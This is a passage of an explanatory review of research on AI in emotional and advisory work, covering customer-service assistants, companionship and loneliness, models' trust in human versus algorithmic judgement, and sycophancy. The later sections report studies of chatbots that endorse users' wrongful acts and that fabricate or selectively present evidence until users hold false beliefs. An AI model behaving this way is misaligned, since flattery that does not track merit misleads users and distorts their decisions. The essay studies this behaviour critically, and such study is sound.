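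The trial shows augmentation in what people write, but it can't show complementarity because no group of replies came from an AI alone. Later studies found that readers often rate messages written by AI above those written by people. The researchers kept the trial off the live platform for safety, so the people who wrote the original posts didn't judge the replies.

When a doctor sends an AI-drafted message, the AI writes first and the doctor checks. Ruben and colleagues' readers rated ChatGPT's replies as most empathetic when they thought a physician had written them, but no physician had edited those replies. Patients may like a message less if they learn that AI helped with it, as Rubin and colleagues' participants did when they suspected such help. A medical message must also be correct, and the earlier experiments on AI advice suggest that a busy doctor might miss some mistakes in a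 well-written draft.

### Customer service

Customer-service agents do emotional labour in Hochschild's original sense, since their employers pay them to stay polite to customers who sometimes swear at them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support by chat to small businesses in the United States. Their employer introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

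The assistant's developers had trained it on past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. They had also trained it to favour replies that express empathy. During a chat, it used the conversation so far to suggest replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw these suggestions and decided what to send. When the system had too little data, the agent received no suggestions.

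Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Lower-skilled agents' messages also became more like those of higher-skilled agents.

Customers became friendlier too. Software scored the mood of their messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the average rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. The mood of agents' messages hardly changed, but it had started at 0.89, so the measure could barely register any extra warmth. Customers may have been responding to kinder wording, clearer English or faster answers, and the study can't separate these effects.

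Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no discernible difference in whether surveyed customers would recommend the agent. A customer can be more pleasant during a chat without thinking better of the agent afterwards. Managers also decided who got the AI assistant and when, so the researchers had to estimate its effect by comparing changes among agents who had it with changes among those who didn't.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomized experiment in early 2024 with 5,940 fairly new customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. About half got an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send, edit or ignore its messages, and on an average day they used a suggestion in 29% of their chats.

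Using the assistant raised customer ratings by an estimated 0.18 points out of 5, but it had no clear effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Before the experiment, more than a third of rated chats had received only one or two points, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The assistant seems to have improved customers' experience of the conversation without solving more of their problems. Only about 15% of chats were rated, so the ratings are less complete than the figures for repeat contacts.

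The weakest agents gained most from the assistant, while the top fifth got lower ratings with it and had more customers return. These top agents were handling several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each one when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that had been working well.

Faster replies can also look less human. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. AI suggestions made agents' messages more informative and more useful for solving problems, and improved their empathy most. But when a human agent took over from a chatbot that had just failed a customer, a very quick reply made the customer suspect another bot, and slower replies improved customers' mood. Customers inferred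 the author from the speed of the reply, which produced a label effect even though the messages had no label.

Empathy also did little for people with repeat complaints, because their problems came from persistent faults, such as bad deliveries, that an agent's kind words couldn't fix.

AI lifted people's mood during a one-day workshop at Procter & Gamble, but its effects on how customer service agents felt were more mixed. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) studied a meal delivery company where some agents had AI for chats but not for their other work. Agents who only handled chats reported feeling better with AI, especially those who were newer or performed poorly. Those who also worked without it felt worse, perhaps because the unassisted work now seemed harder by comparison. AI also made very positive feelings less common,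 and Zhang and Narayandas suggest it may have left agents less deeply fulfilled by their work.

### When AI handles the conversation first

If people are better with emotions, a company might let AI handle routine conversations and pass upset customers to a person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) tested a version of this on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Some workers supervised an AI that resolved suitable chats on its own, and stepped in when it failed. Other workers handled all their chats without the AI.

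Human help preserved service quality when the AI brought in a worker for a technical problem it couldn't solve. It was less effective when the AI brought in a worker because the customer was frustrated or dissatisfied. By then the worker had to deal with both the original problem and the anger the failed conversation had caused or worsened.

Customers weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of failure, so the frustrated ones may have had harder problems to begin with. The comparison still points to a weakness in using emotion as the signal for a handover, because a rule that waits for visible frustration brings workers in when their help is least effective. The effect also depended on when workers stepped in and how much effort they made afterwards, so an earlier handover might work better.

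### Reliance and loneliness

Using AI for emotional support is no longer unusual. The Association for Psychological Science cites surveys in which almost one in four US adults and 13% of adolescents had used it for emotional support or mental health advice. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 404 Media, 2026).

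About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. If that figure and the 33% who use AI as a companion both cover the whole sample, at most 7 of every 33 companion users lack such a friendship, so at least 26 (79%) have one. A lack of close friends therefore doesn't explain why most of these young people use AI as a companion.

Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness. This doesn't show that AI made them lonely, because lonely people have more reason to try it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of those 200 use AI as a friend, compared with a quarter of the other 800. Then 100 of the 300 users are lonely (33%), but only 100 of the 700 non-users are (14%). A survey would find loneliness more than twice as common among users even if AI had no effect on anyone. The same figures could arise if AI increased loneliness, or if something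 else, such as moving to a new town, led to both loneliness and AI use.

In the Association for Psychological Science article, Desmond Ong describes "emotional offloading", in which people who always take their problems to an AI don't learn to handle them on their own. Loneliness can push people to seek company, and an AI that relieves it for an evening might remove that push. An AI that always agrees also gives people less practice with disagreement than friends and family do. Adolescents may be more vulnerable because they are still learning how to form and keep relationships.

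These are hypotheses about habits that form over months or years. The closest evidence here is the 28-day ChatGPT study, in which personal conversations reduced people's stated preference for confiding in a human by 10 points, though 72% of that group would still have chosen a human at the end. That is a reason to take the worry seriously, but the change could be harmless if people turn to AI for small troubles and still see their friends as often. To find out, researchers would have to randomly give some people access to an AI companion and record how lonely they become and how much time they spend with others.

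The effect may also depend on what the AI encourages users to do. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could remind users during emotional conversations to contact other people as well. ElliQ, a companion robot designed to combat loneliness, already prompts its users to contact family and friends.

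## How language models treat human judgement

Researchers have found evidence that language models can undervalue a person's judgement by favouring machines, or overvalue it by agreeing with whatever the person says. Both mistakes give the person's knowledge the wrong weight in the final answer, which makes complementarity harder to achieve.

### Trust ratings and bets

Bo and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in mid-2024. The average trust gap in favour of human experts ranged from 5 points out of 100 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for the larger version of Llama 3. Five of the eight models clearly favoured the human on all 27 tasks, which included estimating air traffic and recommending music.

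The wording of the questions may explain part of this gap. Each question named a relevant expert, such as a cardiologist, but compared that expert with just "an algorithm". The gap narrowed when the researchers described an expert algorithm and widened when they described an "LLM agent", though people scored higher in both cases.

When betting, the models favored the algorithm instead. The human and the algorithm were each more accurate in half the prompts, so an unbiased model would have bet on them equally often. On student performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. Even on heart disease, the most balanced of the six betting tasks, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and made no clear choice in the rest.

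Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regressions imply the following chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

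In 2024, the smaller models chose correctly less than half the time when the human was the better predictor. The labels seem to have caused this, because the models showed no consistent preference when the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms. By 2026, the models had become much better at using the predictors' records, and their remaining preference for algorithms was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

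Stated trust changed too. The average gap between trust ratings for humans and algorithms was now close to zero, and only GPT-5 clearly favoured algorithms on average. Yet all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. Both results can hold if the algorithm's leads are more frequent but smaller than the human's. For example, a model that rates the algorithm 3 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 6 points higher on the other 9 has an average gap of zero.

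The finding that models rate people higher but bet on algorithms therefore applies to the models of 2024. Newer models favour algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets. Bo and colleagues can't identify the cause, but suggest that better reasoning and training data reflecting people's growing acceptance of AI may have contributed.

A model's bets are a better guide than its ratings to whether it treats human judgement fairly. A model may have good reason to rate a cardiologist above an unnamed algorithm when it has no record of how either has performed. When the prompt includes that record, betting on the worse predictor is a mistake, and a system that assigned cases to people or machines this way would keep making it.

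### A taste for model-written text

Models can also favour machines when nobody tells them whose work is whose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. A person had written one description and a model the other, and the choosing model saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, about six for each type of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written text:

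| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human choices provide a check on quality. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the abstracts may have been better, and only the 17 points by which the models' preference exceeded people's suggest a bias. This gap was 53 points for products and almost zero for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Six judges are too few to represent human taste, and models may respond to real merits that these judges missed. But the judges would have to be very unusual to account for the whole gap for products.

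Many models also tend to pick whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this tendency pulls the scores towards 50% and can hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content. If it chooses the model-written text in 90% of its remaining decisions, it scores only 58% overall. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found that in the runs that recorded position, order typically decided the choice for about 40% of items.

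Żatuchin also asked whether models favour their own writing. All five models had both written descriptions and chosen between them, so in the reanalysis Żatuchin could separate a text's general appeal from any extra appeal to the model that wrote it. The extra appeal was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would have detected a true effect of 5 points 97% of the time. The models seem to prefer model-written text in general, with little or no extra preference for their own. One possible reason is familiarity, since earlier research that Żatuchin cites found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

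Hiring may be different. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes an experiment with more than 2,200 résumés in which models favoured the ones they had written. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the researchers' abstract, which puts this self-preference at 68% to 88%, depending on the model. The abstract reports that models preferred their own résumés to other models' as well as to human ones, so a taste shared by all the models would not fully explain the preference. A good applicant who writes without AI could lose out to a weaker one who uses it.

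### Agreement that doesn't track merit

The test for sycophancy in a chatbot is whether it agrees with users less often when they are wrong. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because the user may be right.

Suppose a user is 60% sure of an answer, and a chatbot agrees with 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by 4.5, which raises 60% to 87%. If a second chatbot agrees with 90% of answers whether they are right or wrong, its agreement carries no information, and the user should stay at 60%. A user who mistakes the second chatbot for the first will move to 87%, gaining confidence without evidence. This resembles correlation neglect, because the user counts their own opinion again when the chatbot repeats it.

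Sycophancy can also remove the disagreements that make complementarity possible. In the earlier example, the person is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the AI on 80, and they disagree on 38, of which the AI gets 24 right. If the AI hears the person's answer first and always repeats it, they never disagree and appear to approve of each other's judgement. The pair then scores 70, ten points below what the AI would have scored alone.

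An AI can still be right to give way to the person. Suppose that in 12 of the 38 disagreements the person mentions a relevant fact that the AI lacked, like Meehl's broken leg, and is right in 11 of those 12. An AI that gives way only in these cases gets 11 of them right, along with 23 of the other 26 disagreements and the 56 questions on which both were already right. The total is 90, better than either could do alone. Here the AI gives way because the person has told it something relevant, whereas in the first example it gave way only to the person's opinion.

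### How often models endorse what users did

Agreement is harder to assess when someone asks for personal advice, because there is usually no right answer to compare the reply with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore used human replies and verdicts as the standard in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Between March and August 2025 they tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and measured how often replies that took an explicit stance endorsed the user's action. They published an expanded version in *Science* in 2026.

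On general advice questions, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%. (The published abstract's "49% more often" also appears to mean percentage points.)

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models cleared 51% of them. This figure is hard to interpret because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would have cleared about 50%. The test also included no posters the community had cleared, so it can't show whether models clear innocent users more often than guilty ones.

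The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When models took an explicit stance, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average. The median model took a stance on only 1,432 statements, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. Some of its other replies may still have encouraged the user, for instance by helping without comment.

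These rates describe models from 2025, and more recent evidence suggests that the problem has grown. In the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports on a Stanford study of how known weaknesses in language models change over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses had become worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. This doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 endorse something they shouldn't.

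### What endorsement does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants either imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to replies that endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with endorsement, on a scale of 1 to 7:

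| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral AI style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined conflict. Half of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

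People rated the endorsing AI's replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the AI 6% to 9% more in the first and third experiments, and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on such ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

Participants gave lower ratings for trust and quality to replies they thought came from an AI, but endorsement changed their judgement about as much whether the replies were labelled as AI or not. Endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

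The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences therefore combine the effects of endorsement and criticism, and the effect of a balanced reply might fall anywhere between the two. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised.

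### How a chatbot can mislead a careful user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly to test whether people are vulnerable to sycophancy only because they reason badly. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

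In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but the user starts out at 50%. Each of 100 rounds has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that vaccines are dangerous voices that opinion 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
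3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The first kind of user is naive and assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of whichever side it supports. If 12 more replies support the falsehood than the truth, the odds reach about 130 to 1, or more than 99% confidence in the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial chatbot, such spirals happen by chance in less than 0.8% of conversations.

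Sycophancy makes the next reply depend on what the user already believes. If *b* is the user's current belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is

π*b* + 0.4(1 − π)

Suppose π is 0.6, within the 50% to 70% range that Chandra and colleagues cite for leading models. At the start, *b* is 50% and the chance of a misleading reply is 46%. One misleading reply raises *b* to 60% and the chance to 52%, so the next reply is more likely to mislead than to inform. Likewise, a few early informative replies can make later replies more likely to inform, so simulated users tended to end up confident in either the truth or the falsehood.

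When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users became confident in the falsehood. Even when it was sycophantic only 10% of the time (π = 0.1), spirals into false confidence were clearly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made random false claims misled fewer users than a sycophantic one, so fabrication alone doesn't explain the effect.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which true evidence to present. With two pieces of evidence, at least one is misleading 64% of the time, so a truthful sycophant can support a false opinion in 64% of the rounds in which the user voices it. An impartial chatbot would do so in 40%.

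Chandra and colleagues then simulated informed users, who know how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic (π). These users start by treating every value of π as equally likely, then infer π and the truth together. They spiralled much less often, though still more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the chatbot agreed so constantly that users could tell it was sycophantic. Sycophantic chatbots that selected which truths to tell misled informed users more often than those that fabricated claims, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

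The "ideal Bayesians" of the title need some qualification, because the large effects occur only among naive users, who reason perfectly but from a false assumption about the chatbot. Informed users don't make that assumption. By a standard result in probability called Ville's inequality, they can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π they consider equally likely. The rate can be higher at particular values of π, and Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

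The simulation also assumes that the question has only two answers, that the user knows exactly how reliable the evidence is, and that they consult nobody else for 100 rounds. A real user could ask a doctor, which might stop a spiral early. Real users also reason less well than the simulated ones, which could make spirals more likely. The simulation therefore shows that sycophancy can mislead a careful person, but not how often it does.

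### Can output show admiration?

Someone who admires another person's judgement responds to how good it is. Sycophantic agreement does not count as admiration, because users get it whether they are right or wrong. Training on people's ratings explains it more simply, since that training would produce approving replies even in a model with no regard for anyone.

The evidence that models admire machines is also weak. In Bo and colleagues' tests, models' trust ratings depended on whether the prompt described an "algorithm" or an "expert algorithm", and the next generation of models no longer favoured humans. Models may prefer model-written text because its style is familiar. In one study that Żatuchin cites, rewriting two answers in the same style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

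A model's output can show whether it uses human judgement well, which matters more for complementarity than whether it admires people. To test this, an experimenter could have a user dispute the model's answer in three ways: giving a relevant fact the model lacks, giving an irrelevant fact, or just insisting. A model that changed its answer only for the relevant fact would be giving the user's judgement appropriate weight, whether or not it had anything like admiration.
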